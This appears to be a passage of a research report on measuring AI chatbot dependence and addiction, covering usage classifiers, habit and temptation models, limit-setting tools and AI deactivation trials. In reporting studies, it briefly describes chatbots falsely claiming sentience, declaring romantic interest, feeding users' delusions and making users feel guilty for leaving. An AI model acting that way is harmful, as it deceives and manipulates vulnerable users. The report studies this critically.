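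The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which users speak with ChatGPT. They compared randomly chosen voice users with "power users", who had ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. The power users triggered every classifier more often, sometimes more than twice as often. In a survey of 4,076 people, however, the two groups gave broadly similar answers, and only a minority of each saw ChatGPT as a friend.

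Among about 6,000 ChatGPT power users who spoke mostly English, most people triggered most of the classifiers for emotional use in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Signs of emotional use appeared regularly only in the top tenth of these users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. Because the researchers had already selected this group for heavy use, a list of the heaviest users would consist mostly of people who rarely get emotional with ChatGPT.

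For each person, the researchers also fitted a line to the daily share of conversations that showed a given sign. Most people's lines were flat or falling, but a small group's were rising. The researchers had no information about users' lives, so they could not tell whether the model or something else, such as a bereavement, had caused the increases.

Usage data can be misleading without random assignment, as a comparison of voice and text shows. On the platform, most classifiers found the signs they looked for three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the month-long trial, which randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, ChatGPT showed more emotional signs in text than in either voice mode. Much of the difference on the platform probably came from who chose to use voice and what they wanted to talk about.

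The classifiers' results partly matched what people said about themselves. Among roughly 400 users with both survey answers and enough English conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of affection and of seeking support. This suggests that the classifiers detect attachment, but the researchers did not check whether flagged users slept badly, neglected their work or had tried to stop using ChatGPT.

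### Which messages occur in long conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 users known to have come to harm. These users had developed delusional beliefs during long exchanges with chatbots, for example that they had invented faster-than-light travel or awakened a conscious machine. One of them died by suicide. A language model labelled the 391,562 messages in the logs using 28 codes.

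For each code, the researchers estimated how the rest of the conversation differed after a message with that code:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error.

Raising e to the power of β₁ gives the ratio of the remaining conversation length with the code to the length without it. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after one in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

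The equation shows that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, but it can't show whether they keep people talking. It uses the fraction of the conversation completed, and at the same fraction, twice as many remaining messages means that the whole conversation is twice as long. For example, 50 messages remain halfway through a conversation of 100, and 100 remain halfway through one of 200. Declarations of love may prolong a conversation, or people who talk for hours may eventually make them. Moore and colleagues say that the topics could either promote heavy engagement or result from it.

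A better analysis would compare conversations that had reached the same number of messages and estimate the probability of each ending after its latest message. Even then, users who receive declarations of love from the chatbot may differ from those who don't. Randomly assigning some users to a version that never makes such declarations would solve this problem.

Conversation length is also a poor guide to who is in danger. The median conversation in these logs had only 14 messages, and one person shared just one conversation, of 125 messages, although many of the logs were probably incomplete. By comparison, the average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial exchanged about 300 messages in a month. One of the 19 users contributed 31% of all the messages in the logs, so the overall pattern depends heavily on a few people.

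### Rare cases and false alarms

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company was looking for concerning patterns, such as attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to VnEconomy's *Lần đầu tiên thị phần ChatGPT giảm xuống dưới 50%*. If 0.15% of them still showed these signs, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

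OpenAI warns that with such rare events, small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of the people who are attached in this way and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. Among a million users, with a true share of 0.15%, it would produce

correct flags: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350,

false flags: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985.

Only 12% of the flagged users would be attached. Suppose that 0.15% of users are attached with version A and 0.10% with version B, a reduction of a third. The classifier would flag 1.13% of users with version A and 1.09% with version B, which looks like a reduction of only 4%. With a perfect classifier, an experiment would need about 78,000 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With this classifier, it would need about 870,000 on each.

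Real classifiers can be much less accurate. In a random sample of messages that Moore and colleagues also labelled by hand, their language model flagged 76% of the true cases and 11.8% of the other messages. Of its flags, 39% were correct, a share that high only because true cases were fairly common in these logs. If its error rates were the same for ordinary messages, of which 0.03% show attachment, only about one flag in 520 would be correct. The researchers recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for selecting messages for people to read.

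A classifier's error rate may also differ between versions of the assistant. Many of the classifiers that Phang and colleagues used score the assistant's messages, so a warmer assistant triggers them more often even if users behave the same. An experimenter should therefore judge attachment from the users' messages alone. OpenAI's best-known improvement in this area came after an update to GPT-5, when responses that fell short of the company's guidelines on emotional reliance became about 80% rarer. That figure describes the model's responses, so it doesn't show that users became less attached.

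### Time, other products and privacy

Researchers without access to logs have to ask people how much they use AI, as Zhang and colleagues did. There seems to be no published comparison of reported and logged chatbot time, so the size of the error is unknown. If people's guesses are imprecise, an experiment needs more participants, but the problem is worse if the version of the assistant affects the guesses. Suppose everyone uses the assistant for 60 minutes a day, but people with the unrestricted version get absorbed and guess 40, while people with the restricted version notice the time and guess correctly. A survey would then suggest that the restriction had increased use by half. The word-game trial reduced this problem by asking for time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of every daily session, but it relied on self-reports for what people did afterwards.

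Logged time is also an estimate, because a log records when messages arrive but not whether anyone is reading them. Message counts may not be comparable between typed and spoken conversations. Phang and colleagues point out that people may put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time when speaking.

A company's logs also cover only its own product. If the man who takes his phone to bed finds version B boring and spends 40 of his 60 minutes with a competitor's chatbot, the log will show that his use fell by two thirds, even though he sleeps no longer than before. VnEconomy reports that users are becoming less loyal to a single assistant, and that ChatGPT's market share had fallen to 46.4% by the end of May 2026. *Най-бързо в историята* reports an analysis by the company Sensor Tower, which found that Americans who installed Claude in early 2026 spent 5% less time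 in ChatGPT within a month than they had on average over the previous eight months. Experimenters can ask participants about all the assistants they use, or ask for their phone's record of time in each app, though that record leaves out use on computers.

Privacy limits how well researchers can check these markers. OpenAI's analysis kept only the classifiers' answers, linked to internal user identifiers, and nobody read the conversations. Moore and colleagues removed names from their logs but did read messages. Two of them checked every message the model had labelled as suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 labelled suicidal but only 82 of the 133 labelled violent. A fully automated analysis protects users' privacy better but leaves such errors in the results.

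Phang and colleagues also believe that companies should inform users about experiments on emotional well-being and include only those who agree. Some users with the most informative conversations may refuse. A company could instead calculate the markers itself and give outside researchers only the average and standard deviation for each version, which is enough to estimate the treatment effect. But the researchers could not check how the company had defined a session, or compare a long night of use in the log with what the user said about it the next morning.

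## Economic models of habit and self-control

A usage log records how long someone spent with an assistant, but not how long they would have spent if they had decided in advance. Economists who study addiction try to measure the difference by offering people money to use a product less, or a tool for limiting their own use, and drawing inferences from how they respond.

### Addiction as habit plus a self-control problem

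*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as the combination of *habit formation* and a self-control problem, both of which smokers typically have. Habit formation means that using something today increases the demand for it tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance.

A habit is not necessarily harmful. People who practise the piano get better at it, enjoy it more and play more. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy described a model of *rational addiction*, in which a person takes into account how using something today will change how much they want it later. Such a person may find it very hard to stop, but by their own standards they are not making a mistake. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same research, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) also note that a habit can reflect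 learning or investment. The programmer in the earlier examples may use her assistant more because, after a year with it, she knows how to get good work out of it.

In this report's terms, a strong habit can make someone dependent, while a self-control problem is close to impaired control. Habits and self-control problems reinforce each other. For example, someone who can't resist spending an extra hour with a chatbot tonight will want to use it a little more tomorrow.

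### The model

Allcott and colleagues divide time into three-week periods. In period t, a person uses a product for x(t) hours a day and has a *habit stock* s(t), which represents the accumulated influence of past use. The stock changes according to

s(t+1) = ρ × (s(t) + x(t)),

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much carries over. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and someone with no habit uses the product for 100 minutes a day in one period and then quits. The stock is 30 in the next period, then 9, then 2.7.

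The benefit that a person gets from the product in one period, in dollars, is

u = (η/2) × x² + ζ × x × s + φ × s + (ξ − p) × x.

Here ξ is the value of the first bit of use to someone with no habit, and p is the price per hour, which is normally zero for social media. The number η is negative, so each additional hour is worth less than the one before. ζ determines how much a habit increases the appeal of further use, and φ is the habit's direct effect on the person's life, which could be good or bad.

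*Temptation*, written γ, is the extra pull toward use that a person feels in the moment but did not endorse in advance. When people plan ahead, they judge the coming period by u. When that period arrives, they act as if the benefit were u + γ × x. They may misjudge how tempted they will be, so the model has a separate number for predicted temptation, γ̃. Someone with γ̃ = γ predicts their temptation correctly, and someone with γ̃ = 0 expects to stick to every plan.

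The discount factor δ is the weight people give to the next period compared with this one. The parameter α measures inattention to habit. At 0, people fully consider how today's use will change their later wants, and at 1, they choose as if today's use will have no effect on them. Becker and Murphy's rational addict is fully attentive to habit and neither feels temptation nor expects to.

If people ignore future habit completely, they keep using the product until a little more use no longer seems worthwhile in the moment. That happens at

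x = (ζ × s + ξ − p + γ) / (−η).

This equation adds usefulness (ξ) and temptation (γ), so an equal increase in either has the same effect on use. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two from hours of use, even if the hours are recorded accurately.

### The social media experiment

To separate them, Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment from March to July 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. They recruited participants through advertisements that did not mention phone use. Phone Dashboard, an app built for the experiment, recorded every five seconds which app was open, but not what people were viewing in it. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day.

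A randomly chosen quarter of participants received a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They spent 56 minutes a day less on the six apps than people without the bonus, a drop of 39%. After the payments ended, they still spent 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This lasting reduction is the evidence for habit, although the mechanism is unclear. Some people may have lost touch with online friends, or forgotten what they liked about an app.

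The participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. The model predicts that if they had taken habit fully into account, they would have cut down by 16 minutes a day during the wait to make the paid weeks easier. In the second half of the wait, they cut down by only about two minutes a day. Yet when asked, they correctly predicted that the effect of the bonus would outlast the payments, so they seem to have known about habit but not acted on it.

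The researchers tested self-control by giving 60% of participants, also chosen at random, a *commitment device*, a constraint that people can place on their own future choices. Phone Dashboard let them set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day. When they reached the limit, the app closed. Some participants could then extend the limit at once, others had to wait up to 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. Another example of a commitment device is a savings account in the Philippines that kept customers from withdrawing their own money. According to *Using generative AI to learn is like Odysseus untying himself*, the account was popular with customers.

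Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 89% at some point set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, participants with the tool used the six apps 22 minutes a day (16%) less than those without it. The limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day if people had always kept to them, but many extended them. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone.

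Allcott and colleagues measured how much people valued the limit-setting tool by asking them to choose between keeping it for three weeks and receiving various sums of money. To encourage honest answers, they carried out the choices of a few randomly selected participants. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool, and 58% would give up at least some money.

The researchers also asked people to predict their use over the coming weeks. They first reminded people of their recent use and offered them $1 or $5 for a guess within 15 minutes of the truth. People with neither the bonus nor the limits used the apps six minutes a day more than they had predicted, which suggests that they slightly underestimated their temptation.

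Both treatments also lowered scores on two versions of an addiction questionnaire, but only by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. Such a scale may be too insensitive to rely on, since even a 39% cut in use barely changed the scores. The researchers got a larger effect with a simpler question, which was how much less people would ideally have used their phones in the past three weeks. The bonus narrowed the gap between ideal and actual use by 0.41 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 90 people per group to detect an effect of that size, compared with about 600 for an effect of 0.16. However, part of the improvement is automatic, because people who want to use their phones less get closer to their ideal whenever something reduces their use.

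### How 24 minutes become 48

In their main estimate, Allcott and colleagues find that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the effect of the limits, because the estimate also includes use from habits that temptation has built up.

The bonus makes it possible to express temptation in dollars. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 55.9 minutes a day. The limits reduced it by 24.3 minutes in the first three weeks (the figure of 22 is the average over all 12 weeks). If the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else, then

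γ = 2.50 × 24.3 / 55.9 = $1.09 per hour.

The same conversion turns the six-minute prediction error into $0.27 an hour, so people foresaw about three quarters of their temptation.

The strength of habit comes from how quickly the effect of the bonus faded:

ρ = 12.3 / 19.2 − 19.2 / 55.9 ≈ 0.30.

A second number, λ, is the number of minutes of use that each unit of habit stock adds:

λ = 19.2 / (0.30 × 55.9) ≈ 1.15.

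If someone's temptation disappeared for good, their use would immediately fall by 24.3 minutes a day. Three weeks later, their habit stock would be lower by 0.30 × 24.3, or about 7, which would reduce their use by another 8 minutes a day. This lower use would weaken the habit further, and so on.

| Weeks without temptation | Fall in habit stock | Fall in use, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 24 |
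| 4 to 6 | 7 | 33 |
| 7 to 9 | 12 | 38 |
| 10 to 12 | 15 | 41 |
| Long run | 20 | 48 |

In the long run, the fall in the habit stock settles at ρ / (1 − ρ) times the fall in use, so

total fall = 24.3 + 1.15 × (0.30 / 0.70) × total fall ≈ 24.3 + 0.49 × total fall.

Solving this gives 24.3 / 0.51, or about 48 minutes, which is 31% of 153 minutes. Using the 12-week average of 22 minutes instead of 24.3 would give 43 minutes.

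The experiment directly measured only about half of the estimate, 24 minutes or 16% of use. The rest depends on the model, which fits the data badly here. According to the table, the effect of the limits should have grown to about 41 minutes by the end, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues note this mismatch and suggest that people may have lost motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The estimate could also be too low, because limits that people can extend probably don't remove all temptation, and most of the researchers' alternative calculations gave larger estimates.

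The effect also varies widely around the average. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They stress that people can overuse a product and still benefit from it overall.

### More tempting or more useful

The same brief distinguishes addictive features, which people would rather not have if they could choose in advance, from merely engaging ones, which make people want to allow themselves more use in future. Both increase the time people spend, so an experiment with versions A and B needs to find out whether training on engagement signals made the system more addictive or merely more engaging.

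Suppose people use version B for 48 minutes a day and version A for 68. In the table, the extra 20 minutes come either from temptation or from usefulness. All the figures are invented except the share of their temptation that people foresee, which is three quarters, as in the social media experiment.

| Minutes a day | Version B | Version A, if more tempting | Version A, if more useful |
|---|---|---|---|
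| Planned | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Predicted | 46 | 61 | 66 |
| Actual | 48 | 68 | 68 |
| Reduction with limits | 8 | 28 | 8 |

If version A is more useful, people plan to use it more, and the gap between planned and actual use stays at 8 minutes. If version A is more tempting, their plans don't change, but the gap grows to 28 minutes. Predictions are less informative than plans, because someone who knows their own weakness predicts that they will give in. Paying people to use the assistant less would not separate the two cases, because in the model a price of $2.50 an hour reduces use by the same number of minutes in each column.

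Versions A and B differ even more in the value of limits than in the minutes. The user loses between zero and γ on each tempted hour, or γ/2 on average, and a higher γ also means more such hours, so the total loss grows with the square of temptation. If demand for the assistant responded to price as demand for social media did, a fully aware user would pay about 50 cents for three weeks of limits on version B and about $6.10 on version A, which is more tempting.

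This comparison works for both of the report's recurring examples. The programmer plans to use her assistant for eight hours and does so. If version B is simply worse, her planned and actual use both fall, and the gap between them stays at zero. The man with the phone in bed plans to use it for ten minutes and uses it for an hour. His gap shrinks only if version B makes it easier to stop.

After a few months, habit makes planned use harder to interpret. Temptation builds up a habit, which then increases the time people *plan* to spend. Based on the social media estimates, 20 extra minutes of temptation would eventually lead to about 39 extra minutes of use, 19 of which would appear in people's plans. An experimenter who treated all planned use as a sign of usefulness would then count some use that began as a failure of self-control as a benefit of version A. Asking about plans early, before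 the two groups' habits diverge, helps reduce this error.

The most direct test is to offer limits to a random half of the people on each version and calculate

difference in temptation = (reduction due to limits with version A) − (reduction due to limits with version B).

This takes a large experiment. If each version had as many users as the whole social media experiment, and their use varied as much, the experimenter would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight minutes a day. The limits would also have to cover competing chatbots, or people could switch to those.

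None of these comparisons detects harm from use that people planned. If a chatbot has convinced someone that he invented faster-than-light travel, he may plan to spend the whole weekend on his theory and then do so. Economists would count his use as free of temptation. Training that made an assistant more flattering could also increase the time people planned to spend with it, and this test would count the increase as a benefit.

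### What researchers have tried with AI

There seems to be no published trial that lets chatbot users set their own usage limits, and no published estimate of habit and temptation in chatbot use. The experiment in *Digital Addiction* included web browsers, but it took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released. The closest studies of AI come from education.

Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, gave 885 programming students an AI teaching assistant that explained concepts but did not write code for them. Students could turn off this guardrail with a "See Solution" button. Half of them pressed it for at least one of three problems, and 14% for all three. Their reasons included time pressure and curiosity as well as a lack of self-regulation.

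Pressing the button was not necessarily a lapse, because the instructors had told students they were welcome to use it. The students hadn't chosen the protection and could remove it immediately. A commitment device would have let them decide on Monday whether the button would work on Friday. The number who chose to disable it would have been evidence of a self-control problem.

A chess trial by Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani came closer to measuring temptation. More than 200 students trained for 12 weeks on a platform that alerted everyone to important positions. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* explains that the two randomly assigned groups differed only in that one also had a button that revealed the best move. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students with the button asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the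 last, even though they knew they were relying on it too much. They learned less than half as much as the other group.

This looks like a self-control problem that grew with habit, but the trial can't separate self-control from habit. Requests could also have risen because students discovered how well the button worked, and some may have cared more about winning than learning. Before each week, the researchers could have asked students how many times they wanted to use the button and whether they would give up a small prize to have it removed. Willingness to give up the prize would have shown that a student did not want the help she kept requesting.

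Other designs interrupt people without requiring a decision in advance. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists several from earlier research, such as a dialog in which users choose, after 20 minutes, whether to continue. That choice is hard to interpret because users make it while still tempted. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest that a short delay may work better if temptation fades quickly, since people would then decide when they are less tempted.

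### The cost of resisting

Measures based on use overlook people who resist. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, present a theoretical model in which an AI system can make someone worse off even if that person never uses it. They assume that resisting temptation has a cost,

cost = k × (best immediate reward available − immediate reward chosen)²,

where k is the severity of the self-control problem.

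A doctoral student is working on a difficult project that will bring no reward until next year, so her immediate reward is 0. Her best alternative is a quick project with an expected reward of 0.4 without AI and 0.8 with it. If k is 1, AI raises her cost of resisting from 0.16 to 0.64, although she does the same work. If the cost is high enough, she may abandon the difficult project and do the quick one, still without AI.

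Fudenberg and Levine have no data on whether this happens. In some cases their model predicts that AI will lead people to learn more, because it makes remaining unskilled less comfortable. But experimental evidence supports the idea that resisting temptation is costly. In five studies, Raio and Glimcher (2021) found that people would pay to avoid temptation, and that the amount depended on factors such as stress and the variability of the temptation.

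If resisting version A is tiring, removing the temptation could benefit people whose use would not change. Neither usage logs nor the gap between planned and actual use would show this benefit. Willingness to pay for limits could, which is a good reason to measure it separately.

### Why people ask for limits

People may set limits because they think the researchers want them to. In the social media experiment, the surveys asked participants how much they would ideally use each app and then encouraged them to set matching limits. Allcott and colleagues think that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. In *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, Acland and Chow (2025) offered players of an online game ways to limit their play, and only about 25% used them.

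Demand for commitment may also partly reflect mistakes. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts that committed them to going to the gym. Many accepted and exercised more, but part of the demand came from mistaken beliefs and careless valuations. In *Too much commitment?*, Ek and Samahita (2023) found that a significant share of people overestimated how much they needed a device that removed tempting YouTube videos while they worked.

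Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept limits for 12 weeks rather than accepting an unfamiliar contract once. The people who valued the limits most also tended to have higher addiction scores and a stronger wish to reduce their phone use, which would be unlikely if they had answered at random. A general wish to please researchers matters less in an experiment that compares two versions, because it should affect both groups equally.

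Demand for limits understates self-control problems when people are unaware of them. A man who believes every night that he will stop after ten minutes sees no reason to pay for a limit. Suppose temptation adds 30 minutes a day to people's use of version A, of which they foresee 8, and 20 minutes a day to their use of version B, of which they foresee 15. Demand for limits would be lower with version A, even though it is more tempting. Comparing predicted with actual use would reveal the problem, because people would underestimate their use by 22 minutes with version A and by 5 with version B.

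Prediction errors can also occur without any loss of control, because chatbots gain new abilities every few months and people who find new uses for them will exceed their forecasts. Both groups should therefore have access to the same new features during the experiment.

At work, the user may not be the one who decides how much to use AI. An employee whose manager expects her to draft everything with AI might ideally use it for one hour a day but actually use it for five. That gap reflects her employer's preferences, and a limit would only get her into trouble. Limiting only personal use avoids this problem but leaves out many of the people who rely on AI most. For work use, an experimenter could at least ask who decided to use AI for the task.

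The wish to use AI less can also come from other people's disapproval. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), computing students described repeatedly trying to use AI less and then returning to it, and some compared this to addiction. They felt shame and guilt, which made them watch themselves more closely but did not change what they did. Some of them might have been content with their use if nobody had made them feel that it was cheating. In that case, they would have planned to use AI less than they wanted to, and researchers who measured temptation by the gap between planned and actual use would overestimate it.

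An experimenter could test this by reducing the disapproval for some participants. *Choosing Challenge* (Kuruvila, Serra-Garcia and Song, 2025) is a registered trial in which people choose between easier and harder tasks, with and without an AI adviser. The researchers will remove some of the stigma of using the adviser for a randomly selected share of participants. The trial doesn't include limits, but the same treatment would work with versions A and B. If people who had just read that using AI is acceptable set much looser limits than the others, much of the demand for limits would reflect embarrassment.

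## Experiments that take the AI away

A *deactivation experiment* pays or requires randomly chosen people to go without a product for a set time, whereas limits and hourly bonuses get people to use it less. While people are without an AI assistant, researchers can see whether they suffer withdrawal, what they turn to instead (*substitution*) and whether they take up things they had been neglecting (*recovery*). Once access returns, researchers can see how much people go back to using the assistant.

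Trials that ask people to use a chatbot more can't show how much people have come to depend on it, because nobody has to stop and many participants are new to the product. Someone who has asked ChatGPT instead of her colleagues for two years may have got out of the habit of asking them. Using it for another five minutes a day for a month would hardly change that, but two weeks without it might lead her to ask them again.

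### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran such an experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users. Zhao told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that many researchers had studied people starting to use AI, and her team wanted to know the effects of sustained use. Productivity was the most common use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of participants' past conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

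The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to go without them for one day. The one-day break made it harder for the comparison group to guess what the study was about. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group.

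| Outcome during the two weeks | Effect, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Social interactions, from daily surveys | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 | 0.58 |

There was no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being. The effect on loneliness was small, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to a position where 54% are lonelier. The gap in time spent socialising widened by 0.024 standard deviations a day, or about 0.3 over the two weeks, so a break of a few days might not have been long enough to detect it.

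Zhao and colleagues think AI replaces small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe. At the end, 7.7% of the written responses from the 14-day group described turning to people for help or company that the writers would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 42% described little or no change in the writers' social lives. Participants knew they were going without AI, and some may have reported more contact because they expected it.

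Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts than among newer users (an additional effect of −0.11, p = 0.02). Daily time spent with AI made no difference. These results fit the idea that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, but early adopters may differ from newer users in other ways.

The result for working time says little about lost productivity. Someone can work the same hours and get much less done.

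### Who refused, cheated and left

Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers screened 7,900 people, of whom 2,895 were willing and 1,250 met all the criteria. This requirement excludes people who would lose income without AI, like the programmer in the earlier examples, and people who feel unable to go an evening without it, but keeps people who already wanted a break. The experiment therefore probably understates how unpleasant stopping would be for ChatGPT users in general. It is unknown whether the most dependent users would become more or less lonely without AI.

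Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break. The main analysis includes those who didn't, which dilutes the effect. If using AI during the break had cancelled the whole benefit, the effect on people who complied would be −0.10 / 0.81, or about −0.12. The correction is probably smaller, since a person who used AI once still spent most of the two weeks without it. But someone who used Claude on a phone would have bypassed the block, and the check would have missed it unless they admitted it.

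Dropout is a bigger problem. The final survey reached 86% of the 14-day group but only 74% of the one-day group. One likely reason is money. The 14-day group could earn a bonus of $80 for complying and the one-day group $5.71, although both received up to $22.25 for the surveys. If the one-day group had kept as many people as the other, the extra people would have made up about 13.5% of those who finished. The loneliness result would vanish entirely if these people had become less lonely than the remaining members of their group by

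0.10 / 0.135 ≈ 0.74 standard deviations,

which is implausibly large. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to −0.01, so a difference of only 0.08 would be enough to make the result non-significant. Zhao and colleagues also reweighted the data to account for dropout and got estimates of similar size. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its statistical significance.

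The researchers had planned the experiment to detect an effect of 0.30, three times what they found. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than planned, but it still had to reach about 0.09 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant estimate would be an overestimate.

### After access returned

Two weeks after the break, 442 participants answered another survey. The 14-day group was still less lonely (−0.16, p = 0.02) and also felt more competent and autonomous. They reported spending much less time with AI than the one-day group did (−0.43, p < 0.001).

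The 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records showed no significant difference in time, messages or sessions. This doesn't prove that people misreported their use. Judging by the published p-value, the confidence interval for logged time runs from about −1.0 to +0.8 standard deviations, which includes both zero and the reduction people reported. They may also have cut down on other assistants, which these records don't cover. Or two weeks of abstinence may have led people to think of themselves as light users without changing what they did.

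Problematic use did not differ significantly between the groups either (−0.12, p = 0.08). The confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to +0.01, so the result is compatible with a reduction larger than the effect on loneliness. Scores fell in both groups, so without the one-day group, the researchers might have attributed the whole decline to the long break.

### Four days of work without a chatbot

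Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, studied the experience of stopping in more detail. They asked 11 knowledge workers and students in South Korea who used chatbots frequently to stop for four working days. One person did not follow the instructions, so the researchers analysed data from the other ten.

Participants compared working without a chatbot to living without a dishwasher, a car or Google. They underestimated how long tasks would take, and some worked overtime. One stopped polishing her emails in English. Participants were reluctant to bother other people with questions, but some who asked found people more helpful than the chatbot. Several understood their work better, or felt for the first time in a while that it was their own.

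So the same person may find a break frustrating and also benefit from it. But the study had ten participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how common either reaction is or whether it would have lasted.

Two of the answers show how short breaks can give misleading results. One participant had put tasks off until after the study, which hides part of the effect of losing AI. Another said she would not have taken part if that week had included a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

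For four days, the ten participants filled in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot, with a minimum of five entries a day. Counting urges is a promising way to measure withdrawal, but the minimum made this count unusable. The researchers collected exactly 200 entries, which is the fewest the participants could have written under that rule.

### When companies change or retire a chatbot

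Companies sometimes withdraw a chatbot, or the version people are used to, without asking users. This also affects people who would not have agreed to stop using it for $40 a week.

In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts). The number of posts per day also quadrupled, so the posts before and after the change may have come from different people.

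In one study, researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning was 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Expected disappointment was no higher for Replika than for a favourite app or car. This suggests that many users would experience the loss as the end of a relationship. However, people may predict their own grief badly, and the researchers recruited these users from Replika's official communities.

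A later study by De Freitas's team compared the Replika update with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 in August 2025. Harvard Gazette reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT forums. According to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026), the reaction to GPT-5 peaked immediately and faded faster than the reaction to the Replika update. OpenAI had announced its change and Replika had not, but the products and their users also differ, so the comparison can't show that the warning helped.

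*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to bring GPT-4o back. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Many people also objected to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who campaign in public may exaggerate their feelings. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days but later announced that developers would lose access in February 2026.

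These protests matter for the trial of versions A and B because some existing users will mourn version A if a company replaces it, even if version B is better for them. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Mourning averaged 51 points if the update made their companion cold, 39 if it did so but they could switch back, and 8 if it changed nothing and they could not switch back. Distress therefore depends partly on how a company makes a change. Experimenters could avoid this reaction by recruiting people who have used neither version, but they would then learn less about established users.

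### Why missing AI does not show harm

If people who lose access to an AI system are upset, get less done and want a lot of money to go through it again, that is evidence that they depend on it, but not that it harms them. People who lost their electricity for two weeks would react the same way, and it doesn't follow that they would be better off using less of it.

Grief is also a poor sign of harm. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, treats distress at separation as one of four normal features of attachment, along with seeking closeness, finding comfort and gaining the confidence to do other things. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* says distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a digital support service, and distinguishes grief from the symptoms of behavioural addiction.

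De Freitas adds that some companion apps act hurt when users try to leave, so that users feel responsible for them. A person who feels guilty about abandoning a chatbot may miss it less than one who has lost a source of comfort. Researchers should ask separately whether people feel guilty and whether they miss the chatbot, because a company could stop its chatbot from making users feel guilty without making it less supportive.

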